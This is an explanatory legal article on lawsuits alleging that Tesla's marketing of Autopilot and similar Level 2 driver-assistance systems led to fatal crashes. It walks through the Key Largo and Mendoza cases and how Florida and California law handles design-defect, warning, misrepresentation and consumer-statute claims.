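# Misleading-marketing claims over fatal crashes involving driver-assistance software

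## What is driver-assistance software, and who can sue after a fatal crash?

Driver-assistance software does part of the work of driving a car, such as holding a speed or staying in a lane, while the person behind the wheel remains responsible for the rest. People have died in crashes with such software switched on, and some of their families have sued the carmaker. In many of these lawsuits, the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the company's marketing, including its name for the system, its videos and its executives' statements, led the driver to trust the software too much and stop watching the road. The company usually replies that it told drivers to stay attentive, and that a driver who looks away causes his own crash. Most of the rulings on this argument concern Tesla, and most come from Florida and California. Product liability in the United States is largely state law, so a Florida ruling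 does not settle the question in California.

### What the software does and what it leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The lawsuits here mainly involve Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed at the same time. The driver must watch the road constantly and take over as soon as the software makes a mistake.

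Most of the cases involve Tesla's Autopilot, which combined two features, according to TechSpot. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. Autosteer uses lane markings to keep the car centred in its lane, including through curves. In the 2019 version, neither feature stopped the car for stop signs or traffic lights.

Automatic emergency braking does not drive the car, though a driver could easily confuse it with features that steer or control speed. It applies the brakes when the car detects a likely frontal collision, mainly to make the impact less severe. A companion feature, forward collision warning, flashes and sounds an alert. Lawyers disagree about which features Autopilot includes. In the Florida case that is the main example here, Tesla counted the braking and warning features as part of the Autosteer package, while the plaintiffs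 counted only cruise control and Autosteer.

The driver remains responsible for nearly everything that matters in an emergency. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes SAE's guidance that a Level 2 driver must "brake, accelerate, and steer just as if the system is not engaged". The driver also decides where to use the system. Its operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions engineers designed it for. For Autosteer that meant highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

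A car with a Level 2 system needs driver monitoring, a way to check that the driver is still paying attention. For years Tesla relied on a sensor that detected the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel. Owners learned to fool it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A driver who ignored warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he shifted into Park and back into Drive.

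From Level 3 upwards, the software does all the driving within its operational design domain, and from Level 4 upwards, nobody in the car has to be ready to step in. Tesla now runs a service of this kind while also selling cars that need supervision everywhere, which makes the distinction harder for the public to follow. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla's Robotaxis operated in six US metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones and on low-speed routes, and that those in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried a safety driver. Tesla's latest target for allowing unsupervised driving in customers' own cars is the second quarter of 2027, and then only for owners who add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet.

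Tesla no longer sells Autopilot in the United States or Canada. For nearly seven years it included both Autopilot features, cruise control and Autosteer, in every new car, but it dropped Autosteer from the standard equipment in January 2026 (Electrek, 2026). New cars still come with the cruise control, but buyers who want Autosteer must subscribe to a more capable package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which costs $99 a month according to CBT News and also requires an attentive driver. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in October 2026, though this count includes people who had bought the package outright (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*). That month Tesla renamed the package Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after German objections that "Full Self-Driving" misled people (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops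 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). It kept the American name. Cars built with Autopilot will remain on the road, and the subject of lawsuits, for years.

Other carmakers also sell Level 2 systems. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways that the company has mapped, while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. In the Florida case against Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that by 2019 Cadillac, a GM brand, was already preventing drivers from using Super Cruise outside its operational design domain, so Tesla could have done the same. Tesla answered that its design met the industry standards of 2019, under which the driver alone chose when and where to use the features.

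### The crash at Key Largo

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019. On the night of April 25 that year, he was driving the roughly 100 miles from his office in Boca Raton to his home in Key Largo. He was a few miles from home, on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane rural road that is unlit for most of its length and ends at a T-intersection with a stop sign.

McGee had Autopilot on. The cruise control would go no faster than 45 mph on that type of road, so he pressed the accelerator to reach 62, which overrode the cap but left the steering feature running. A little over a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he held the pedal down. McGee was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight. He dropped the phone and bent down to get it.

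By then the car had detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, but it did not alert McGee to any of them. The emergency brakes never engaged, although they and the collision warning could work at speeds up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert. The car did not record why. McGee drove through the intersection and into the side of the Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died. Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her, survived with severe injuries.

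Much of Tesla's defence relies on McGee's own statements. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down and had dropped his phone. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds at 62 mph, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that people drop phones in cars without Autopilot, and that drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign.

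The plaintiffs' account begins with how McGee had been using the car before the final drive. In three months he had received 23 strikeouts for inattention, many of them less than ten minutes apart. Often he pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final drive he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. The plaintiffs said Tesla recorded all this and did little to restrict him. They also relied on his testimony that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, even though he knew he was responsible for driving.

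Both sides agreed that McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way down, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had switched off automatic braking. Tesla also argued that no manufacturer's car from that model year could have stopped or slowed itself before hitting a black SUV side-on in the dark at that speed.

The accelerator pedal is likely to matter in other cases. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said that Autopilot was on. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the family sued both him and Tesla. Federal crash investigators later found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot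 In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Tesla therefore has a much stronger argument in that case than in the Key Largo case that a human was driving.

### Three kinds of plaintiff

After a fatal crash, the person suing may be a relative of the driver, a passenger (or a passenger's family), or someone who was never in the car. All of them can make the same accusations about the software and the marketing, but their chances of winning differ.

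The driver's family has the most natural claim to have been misled, since the driver chose the car and may well have seen the advertising. But if he looked away from the road, his carelessness counts against his relatives under the rules of comparative fault, by which a jury divides responsibility in percentages. California courts reduce the family's compensation by the driver's share, however large it is. In Florida, for crashes since a 2023 change in the law, the family gets nothing if the driver's share is more than half. In the Huang case, mentioned in Marquette's account, a Tesla driver died when his car hit a concrete highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. His family settled with Tesla just before trial. Families also have to rely on other people's memories and whatever the driver left on his phone and computer to show what he believed Autopilot would do, whereas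 McGee could testify about his own beliefs.

Passengers are in a better position on fault because they weren't driving, but they usually lack a direct link to the marketing. They may not know what the company promised, or may know it only from the driver. In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck standing across a highway in Contra Costa County, California. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injured his brother Caleb in the passenger seat. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), covers the crash and the confidential settlement that ended the family's lawsuit. A case like this is awkward because any blame a jury puts on the driver falls on the passenger's own brother.

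Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had neither bought nor driven the car. They were standing next to a parked SUV and could not reasonably be blamed for the crash. Marquette University Law School noted that theirs was the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the victim was a third party. This weakened Tesla's usual strategy of blaming the driver but did not defeat it. McGee, the driver, had settled separately with the plaintiffs, but a Florida jury can still assign part of the fault to a driver who is not a defendant at trial, which reduces the compensation the company owes.

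A bystander's claim is weak on reliance, the requirement that someone believed a statement and acted on it. Judge Beth Bloom threw out the negligent misrepresentation claim because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. She held that under Florida law, it was not enough that McGee might have relied on Tesla's statements. She let the failure-to-warn claim go ahead. Florida courts regularly allow people to sue over poor warnings on a product that somebody else was using, and Tesla had not argued otherwise.

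### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege what happened and name their legal claims. They don't have to prove anything yet. Neima Benavides, representing her dead relative's estate, filed hers in a Miami-Dade County court on April 22, 2021, three days before the second anniversary of the crash. Florida generally gives families two years to sue over a death. Tesla moved the case to federal court, where the judge still applied Florida's liability law. Angulo sued in 2022, and the court joined the two cases.

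The company can then file a motion to dismiss. To rule on it, the judge treats the alleged facts as true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Allegations of fraud must be specific, so a complaint that identifies the statement, the speaker and the date has a better chance of surviving than one that objects to hype in general terms. In the Mendoza case, the judge dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information but allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to continue.

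Discovery comes next, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. It is slow and expensive, but nearly essential in a case about marketing, because a family can't get a company's internal surveys or the car's data just by asking. In the Key Largo case, discovery produced McGee's testimony and the vehicle data from which the plaintiffs' expert concluded that the car had detected the obstacles.

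Summary judgment is the last big obstacle plaintiffs face before a jury trial. The company argues that no fact that matters is genuinely in dispute and that it must win on the law. The judge reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, who need enough for a reasonable jury to find for them on every element of a claim. That includes showing that the company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing the harm. Expert witnesses are often decisive. Florida law requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, and a federal judge must first decide whether each expert is qualified, uses reliable methods and would help the jury.

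Judge Bloom ruled on these issues in a 98-page order on June 26, 2025. She excluded the opinion of one of the plaintiffs' experts about driver training, and some of Tesla's crash tests, which its expert had run in daylight at 25 mph. She allowed the claims of design defect and failure to warn to proceed but rejected the misrepresentation claim. She also rejected a claim of defective manufacture, because nobody had shown that McGee's car differed from the design Tesla intended. The plaintiffs could also ask for punitive damages.

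Fortune (2025) reported as the Benavides trial opened that lawsuits against Tesla over crashes often end in dismissal or settlement. The Benavides plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused, Fortune (2025) reported after the verdict. At trial, the plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that their account was more likely true than not. Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard. On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and returned a $243 million verdict against it.

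The losing side can still ask the trial judge to undo the verdict. It must show that no reasonable jury could have reached the verdict on the evidence, that serious errors made the trial unfair, or that the damages are higher than the law allows. Tesla (2025) made all three arguments in its post-trial motion, claiming among other things that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that the jury should not have heard some of Musk's statements. Judge Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026).

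The last stage is an appeal, in which the judges hear no witnesses and do not reweigh the evidence. They look for legal mistakes by the trial judge and for a verdict that the evidence could not support. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and two outside groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the business lobby, urged the court to throw out the whole verdict and lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) summarises the other brief, which challenges only the $200 million in punitive damages, on the ground that the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

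## Which legal claims can rest on misleading marketing?

Neither Florida nor California has a legal claim called "misleading marketing", so after a fatal crash the family's lawyers have to fit that argument into a claim the courts already recognise. Each claim has its own elements, the facts a plaintiff must prove to win. In a product-liability claim, the fault lies in the car or its warnings, and the advertising is evidence of what people expected, while in a deception claim the advertising itself is the wrong. The difference matters most to bystanders, because a badly designed car can kill someone who never saw its advertising and so could not have relied on it.

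The Benavides plaintiffs sued Tesla on four claims. In her June 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Judge Bloom sent design defect and failure to warn to trial and ended the other two, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Defective manufacture has little to do with marketing, since it applies when a car leaves the factory different from its design. The plaintiffs had no evidence of such a difference, but argued that the claim should go to trial because experts had not settled whether mistakes in developing artificial-intelligence software are design or manufacturing defects. Judge Bloom called this argument "specious". Negligent misrepresentation was the only one of the four claims in which the alleged wrong was Tesla's marketing itself.

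### Design defect and what consumers expect

A plaintiff claiming a design defect in Florida must prove that the defendant made the product, that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect caused an injury. Liability is strict, so the plaintiff need not show that the company was careless. Florida juries have two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer alternative.

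Marketing matters most under the consumer-expectations test, because that test holds a manufacturer to the expectations it creates. Pariente (2015), writing for the Florida Supreme Court in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, preferred the test for this reason. She reasoned that a manufacturer plays a "pivotal role in crafting the image of a product", and that this image persuades people to buy it. William Aubin, a construction supervisor, breathed in dust from joint compounds and texture sprays in the early 1970s and was diagnosed with an incurable cancer in 2008. A jury held Union Carbide, which had supplied asbestos for such products, partly responsible. An appeal court threw out the judgment, in part because it thought that risk-utility was the only proper test and that Aubin should have shown a safer alternative design. The Supreme Court rejected that view and ordered the lower court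 to reinstate the $6.6 million judgment.

In a case like Key Largo, advertising reaches the verdict in five steps:

1. The company tells the public what its software can do. In September 2016, for example, Musk said Tesla was confident that its radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on.
2. Statements like that, together with the product's name, shape what an ordinary consumer expects. Jurors consider a typical consumer, so at this step the plaintiffs need not show that the driver heard any particular statement.
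3. Jurors decide whether the driver used the car as intended, or in a way the company could foresee. Since the car allowed Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road, the plaintiffs could call McGee's use foreseeable.
4. They compare what the car did with what the consumer expected. McGee's car neither braked for the SUV nor warned him of it.
5. They decide whether the defect was a substantial cause of the injuries. The driver's own beliefs become relevant here, because a driver who expected nothing from the software would have had no reason to lean on it.

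Judge Bloom used McGee's beliefs in this way. She rejected Tesla's argument that he was the only cause of the crash, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid it.

In the rest of her design-defect ruling, though, she relied little on marketing and mainly on the plaintiffs' experts, who criticised where Autopilot would switch on, how it monitored drivers and how its cruise control worked, and who said that the design made drivers complacent. She addressed consumer expectations more directly when she ruled on Tesla's crash tests, describing the whole dispute as whether an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect Autopilot to avoid a broadside collision, at night, with a vehicle outside its lane. Tesla's daylight tests, in which cars approached the back of a target in their own lane, could not help the jury decide that.

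Tesla responded in its post-trial motion that no ordinary consumer would expect a car to do something no other car could do, let alone to stop while the driver was pressing the accelerator. It said that in 2019, emergency braking across the industry reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. It also relied on a Florida statute that requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the company made the product, rather than when the injury happened.

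The trouble with this answer is that ordinary consumers don't study braking standards. They learn what a car can do largely from the company selling it, and if the company exaggerates, they may expect more than any engineer could build. The accelerator is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. Anyone who has used ordinary cruise control knows that pressing the pedal overrides it, so a consumer may not expect the car to override the pedal.

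The test can also help the defence. Pariente observed that manufacturers have asked for the test themselves when the danger was open and obvious. A carmaker could argue that no driver expects to be safe while looking for a phone on the floor of a moving car.

Carmakers may also try to stop jurors from applying the consumer-expectations test. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) described a Florida case about a complex medical device in which the trial judge instructed jurors on risk-utility alone. The appeal court accepted this despite *Aubin*, because ordinary expectations are a poor guide to a complicated device that patients can get only through a doctor. Driver-assistance software is also complicated, but Tesla advertises and sells it directly to the people who use it. The case is therefore weak support for a carmaker, though a court could still find the software too technical for the test.

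California has the same two tests but limits the consumer-expectations test more tightly. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's Supreme Court reserved that test for cases in which everyday experience lets jurors judge how safe a product should have been. *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler's operation* (Axelrad, 2026) describes a recent example, *Harcourt v. Tesla*. A mother left her Model X parked with the doors open and the key fob inside. Her two-year-old climbed in and drove the car into her, injuring her legs and pelvis. She sued under the consumer-expectations test, and a California appeal court agreed with the trial judge that the test did not apply.

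A crash on Autopilot is much closer to ordinary driving than that, and advertising gives the public definite expectations of the software. The defence would reply that few jurors know from experience how software should treat an SUV parked beyond a T-intersection. A plaintiff who lost this argument in California could still rely on that state's version of the risk-utility test. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

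### Why marketing counts for less under risk-utility

A safer design is no cheaper or easier to build because the company gave its product a modest name. For that reason the risk-utility argument is mostly about engineering. In Benavides, the plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore proposed several changes, such as:

- blocking Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements,
- keeping Autopilot within its operational design domain, and
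- explaining to drivers why the system had shut them out.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road.

Tesla replied that these ideas were rare in 2019 and had drawbacks. More than 70 models offered driver assistance that year, but only the Cadillac CT6 used geofencing, which restricts a system to approved roads, and only four cars used driver-facing cameras. Tesla considered the CT6 a poor comparison because Cadillac had designed it for hands-free driving and therefore had to choose its roads carefully. Tesla also argued that geofencing would deny drivers a useful safety feature on other roads, and that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause new crashes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar argument in its brief to the appeals court, opposing any legal duty to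 adopt non-standard automotive features.

Marketing can still add to the risk side. Pariente quoted a list of factors that courts may consider when they judge an alternative design, including the likelihood and severity of harm, the instructions and warnings, and expectations arising from "product portrayal and marketing." A misleading name probably has its greatest effect on the likelihood of harm. If the name leads more drivers to look away, a weak monitoring system becomes more dangerous than it would be in a car with a plainer label.

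A Florida plaintiff can win on either test, because the state's standard jury instructions treat them as alternative definitions of a defect. Judges differ, however, on whether the risk-utility test requires a reasonable alternative design. Under *Aubin*, plaintiffs may offer one but do not have to. Federal judges applying Florida law, including Judge Bloom, have described it as part of what the plaintiff must show. Plaintiffs are therefore safer offering one, as the Benavides plaintiffs did.

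### Failure to warn

In Florida, a plaintiff suing over a warning must prove that it was inadequate, that the inadequacy caused the injury, and that the injury came from use of the product. The company must first have had a duty to warn, and it has none if the danger is obvious or commonly known, or if the user already knows about it.

Tesla relied on that exception, arguing that every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road. In her order, Judge Bloom considered the narrower question of whether it was obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous. She found that reasonable people could disagree, mainly because of Tesla's own marketing. The name "Autopilot" suggested a more capable car than Tesla was selling. Musk had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and the company's website carried a safety report intended to show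 the same thing.

Marketing evidence is much easier to use here than in a deception claim. The plaintiffs only have to show that Tesla's publicity could have hidden the danger from a reasonable person, not that Tesla lied or that McGee believed any particular statement. Judge Bloom wrote that McGee's own awareness of the statements was "irrelevant" to what they must show.

McGee's knowledge of the danger still mattered, because Tesla owed him no warning about a risk he already understood. He had accepted that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it. Judge Bloom distinguished this from knowing that the car might not brake if he stopped paying attention. A juror could believe that McGee considered himself in charge of the car but was confident that it could take over.

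The claim's main weakness is causation. McGee testified that he had never looked at the owner's manual, and in Florida a person who did not read a warning usually cannot blame its wording. The claim survived because the plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's electronic manual was hard to reach, which could explain why he had not read it. Even a better warning might not have helped, since McGee kept returning to Autopilot after strikeouts. Tesla argued that there was no evidence any particular warning would have changed what he did.

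A bystander's claim over an inadequate warning can also fail because the driver never read the warning. In *Lopez v. Southern Coatings* (1991), a woman sued a paint manufacturer for failing to tell the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could harm the breathing of people nearby. Florida courts cite the case as an example of a bystander suing over a warning meant for someone else, and for the rule that an inadequate warning cannot have caused the harm if the person it was meant for never read it.

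### Negligent misrepresentation

Negligent misrepresentation is a claim about a careless falsehood. In Florida, the plaintiff must prove four things:

- the defendant made a false statement of material fact, believing it to be true,
- the defendant should have known that it was false,
- the defendant meant the plaintiff to rely on it, and
- the plaintiff did rely on it, justifiably, and suffered harm as a result.

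Plaintiffs benefit from not having to prove dishonesty. An executive who sincerely believed his own exaggerations could still expose the company to this claim. But one element is the plaintiff's own reliance, which neither victim could show.

Their lawyers argued that no Florida decision had ruled out a claim by someone hurt because another person relied on a misleading statement. They said it should be enough if McGee had trusted Tesla's statements and hit two people as a result. They cited *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond* (2008), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let plaintiffs sue under a federal racketeering law over a mail fraud that had deceived someone else.

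Judge Bloom answered that *Bridge* was about fraud. She cited *Gilchrist Timber v. ITT Rayonier* (1997), a land-sale case in which the Florida Supreme Court explained that liability for fraud reaches further than liability for negligent misrepresentation, because a person who lies is more to blame than one who is careless. Negligent misrepresentation follows the ordinary rules of negligence, so a company is liable only to people it owes a duty of care. There was no evidence that Tesla's statements ever reached the two victims, so she found no relationship that could create a duty to give them accurate information.

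It is a little strange that a Florida bystander can recover damages if Tesla designed or explained its car badly, but not if Tesla carelessly described the car to the driver who hit her. The plaintiffs stressed this, since Florida already protects bystanders from defective products. But there is a good reason for the limit, because a public statement can reach millions of people, and without some limit a company could owe compensation to anyone those people went on to injure.

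California may be more generous to bystanders. The plaintiffs cited *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), among other cases. In it, a student alleged that a school administrator had molested her. He had got the job with the help of glowing references from former employers, who allegedly knew of earlier complaints about him. The California Supreme Court let her sue over the references even though the new employer, not she, had relied on them. A California bystander could argue that Autopilot advertising similarly misleads the driver and leads to a foreseeable victim being hurt. The defence would say that a reference for one named man is very different from an advertisement to the whole public, and that a court should not extend the duty that far.

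### Fraudulent misrepresentation and concealment

For fraudulent misrepresentation, a California plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or made it recklessly, and intended people to rely on it. The plaintiff must also show that the person misled reasonably relied on the statement and that this reliance caused harm. Proving what the company knew is the hardest part, because an over-optimistic prediction is not a lie if the speaker believed it. Another obstacle is that puffery, which is praise no reasonable person would take as fact, cannot support a fraud claim.

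The fullest ruling on these points in a driver-assistance case is *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, over the fire-truck crash in Contra Costa County. Taking the family's allegations as true, Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading. He pointed especially to allegations that Tesla employees had worried about the name and that German regulators had asked Tesla to change it. He let the misrepresentation claims go ahead, which meant only that the name could support a fraud claim. The parties settled before a jury could decide whether it did. He also warned that the name was the only statement the family had specifically said the driver relied on.

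Concealment is fraud by silence. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant deliberately hid an important fact, that the victim would have acted differently if they had known it, and that harm resulted. Most importantly, the defendant must have had a duty to disclose the fact. Companies have no general duty to tell the public everything they know, and in California the duty normally comes from a relationship or transaction between the two sides. A half-truth, meaning an accurate statement that leaves the listener with a false belief, can also create a duty to disclose the rest.

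An outright lie creates no such duty. Suppose a previous owner wrecked the front end of a used car in a crash, and a buyer asks the current owner whether the car has ever been in one. "I've never crashed it" is a half-truth, and the seller has to disclose the earlier crash. If he answers "no", he has lied. More detail wouldn't complete that answer, because it is false, and the buyer already has a claim for misrepresentation.

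The argument that preserved the Mendoza family's misrepresentation claims defeated their concealment claim. Under a California rule, a merely implied assertion cannot support a misrepresentation claim. The name "Autopilot" survived that rule because the family alleged that it was affirmatively misleading, a lie rather than a half-truth. Judge Chhabria accepted this description, so the misrepresentation claims survived but the concealment claim failed. If the name was simply false, it gave Tesla no duty to add the missing context, and the name was the only misleading statement that the family had said the driver heard and relied on.

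The family might have done better by arguing both versions in the alternative. People who defend the name often say that an aircraft's autopilot also needs an attentive pilot. If a jury accepted that comparison, the name would be accurate but incomplete, and therefore a half-truth. Judge Chhabria gave the family 14 days to amend the claim and said they could also try to revive it if discovery produced supporting evidence. He doubted that they needed the claim, since it overlapped heavily with the misrepresentation claims.

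### California's consumer statutes

Three California statutes deal with misleading advertising more directly than the claims above, but they are poorly suited to claims over a fatal crash.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. The False Advertising Law bans advertising statements that a company knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. A private plaintiff can sue under either law only if she lost money or property because of the violation. If she wins, she can get her money back and a court order to stop the violation, but no compensation for an injury or a death.

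The Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids a list of sales practices, including claiming that a product has characteristics or uses it lacks. A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages and sometimes punitive damages. But the Act protects only individuals who buy or lease something for personal, family or household purposes. The plaintiff must also show that the forbidden practice caused her loss, and must give the company notice and 30 days to correct the problem before suing for damages.

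This suits buyers who say they overpaid, particularly when they sue as a group. A legal blog post, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), quotes a ruling that let owners proceed partly as a class. The judge acknowledged that a website might not normally be enough to show that all of a carmaker's customers had seen the same claims. But Tesla sells without independent dealers, and its Autopilot page was usually the only detailed written description buyers had. She thought buyers of an expensive software package were highly likely to have visited the website.

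For a bereaved family, the main value of these statutes may be the evidence that lawsuits under them uncover. Florida's equivalent, the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, helps even less because it excludes claims for personal injury and death.

### Who could bring which claim at Key Largo

The table applies these rules to the Key Largo crash. Florida law governs every row except the last, which covers a hypothetical case where McGee bought his car and crashed it in California. The passenger is also hypothetical. McGee was not a party at the trial, so his column shows what he, or his family if he had died, could have argued against Tesla.

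| Claim | McGee or his family | A passenger in his car | Benavides Leon's family and Angulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Available, but his share of the blame would reduce any award | Available, with little or no blame of her own | Went to trial |
| Failure to warn | Available but difficult: he knew he was responsible for driving and had not read the manual | Available, but his failure to read the manual could defeat it | Went to trial |
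| Negligent misrepresentation | Available if he relied on a false statement by Tesla | Only if she relied on one herself | Rejected: no reliance and no duty of care |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Available if he relied on a false statement and Tesla knew it was false | Only if she relied on one herself | Not part of the case; fraud reaches further than negligence, but their lack of reliance would still be a serious obstacle |
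| Concealment | Possible, because he bought the car, but he must show that Tesla had a duty to disclose | Unlikely: she had no dealings with Tesla | Unlikely: they had no dealings with Tesla |
| California's consumer statutes | Available as a buyer, mainly to recover money he overpaid | None: she bought nothing | None: they bought nothing |

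## Must the driver have seen and believed the marketing?

A plaintiff who sues over a false statement has to prove that a particular person relied on it, but one who sues over a defective design does not have to prove that the driver ever saw an advertisement. Families' lawyers have tended to bring both claims together, partly because it is hard to establish years later what a driver watched or read.

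### The chain from statement to crash

In a crash case, reliance is part of a longer chain of causes. The company makes a false statement that reaches the driver and leads him to believe the car can handle more than it can. So he stops watching the road, and the car hits something as a result. The plaintiffs have to show that each step probably happened and led to the next. Even a plainly false statement does not help them if it never reached the driver, or if he would have looked away anyway.

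Many misrepresentation rules come from sales and other business dealings, where reliance is easy to date because the buyer relies when he pays. A driver relies on the marketing while driving, perhaps years after the sale. One buyer might choose a Tesla for its acceleration, watch a video of Autopilot a month later and start reading his phone on the highway. Another might pay for FSD because of Musk's promises and still watch the road. If a tyre bursts and he crashes, he may have a claim for the money he spent on the software, but the promises did not cause the crash.

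By the time of the crash, the driver has often used the system for months, and he may have come to trust it more from uneventful commutes than from any advertisement. A carmaker can argue that the marketing no longer influenced him by then. The plaintiffs can answer that it need not have been the only influence. In California, the false statement only has to have played a substantial part in what the person did. Reliance on the statement must also be reasonable, and carmakers argue that it cannot be when the car's own screen displays warnings to pay attention.

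### What McGee saw and what he believed

George McGee survived the Key Largo crash and testified, so the evidence about him is unusually full. Judge Bloom set it out in her 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. It is weakest on whether Tesla's marketing reached him and influenced his purchase. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla released a commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that he had seen it, or that he had heard or read anything Musk had said about the 2019 Model S. McGee did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy. He said he chose the car because it had the most advanced autonomous driving package, which he thought would help with his 100-mile drive home.

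He did testify, though, that his beliefs about Autopilot came from looking at information on the vehicle, and that he had probably watched videos about its features online or on Tesla's website. One showed Tesla drivers using the car hands-free. This is some evidence of exposure, but it is a poor basis for a fraud or misrepresentation claim, because "probably watched" is vague and a video of someone taking his hands off the wheel may accurately record what happened.

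There is much better evidence of what McGee believed. He thought that on Autopilot the car would stop for other cars, and that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". He also knew that it would not stop in all circumstances and that it did not respond to stop signs or traffic lights. Tesla could therefore argue that he knew the car would not stop at the stop sign, while the plaintiffs could argue that he did not expect it to hit the parked car on the other side.

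The plaintiffs depended on one of their experts, Mary Cummings, to link McGee's belief to his inattention. In her opinion, McGee felt that the car would make up for his lapses, so dropping a phone did not seem serious. McGee had not testified to that. Cummings also conceded that she could not know whether he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and that any opinion on this would be speculative. McGee told the police at the scene that he had looked down and had "been using cruise control". He might have been explaining why he felt able to look down, or just describing the drive.

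Nobody disputed that inattention led to the crash. McGee's admission that he could have avoided it helped Tesla to blame him, but it also let the plaintiffs show the connection easily.

The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because the victims themselves had not relied on the marketing. Even if McGee's reliance had been enough, the gaps in his evidence would probably have defeated the claim. The plaintiffs could show that he trusted his car too much, but a jury would have had to guess which false statement, if any, had persuaded him.

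### One name and six years of statements

Genesis Mendoza, the driver, died in the fire-truck crash, so his family could not ask him what he had believed. They accused Tesla and Musk of making many false statements over six years, but the only one they specifically alleged he had relied on was the name "Autopilot". Tesla asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the two sides' written allegations. In May 2025, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the misrepresentation claims proceed because of the name. But he wrote that to use any other statement at summary judgment or trial, the family would need evidence that Mendoza had relied on that particular statement.

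A product's name is the easiest statement to connect to a driver. He might never have opened Tesla's website or followed Musk on social media, but if he used Autopilot, he almost certainly knew what it was called. His family would still have to show that he took the name as a promise about what the car could do, and that this affected how he drove.

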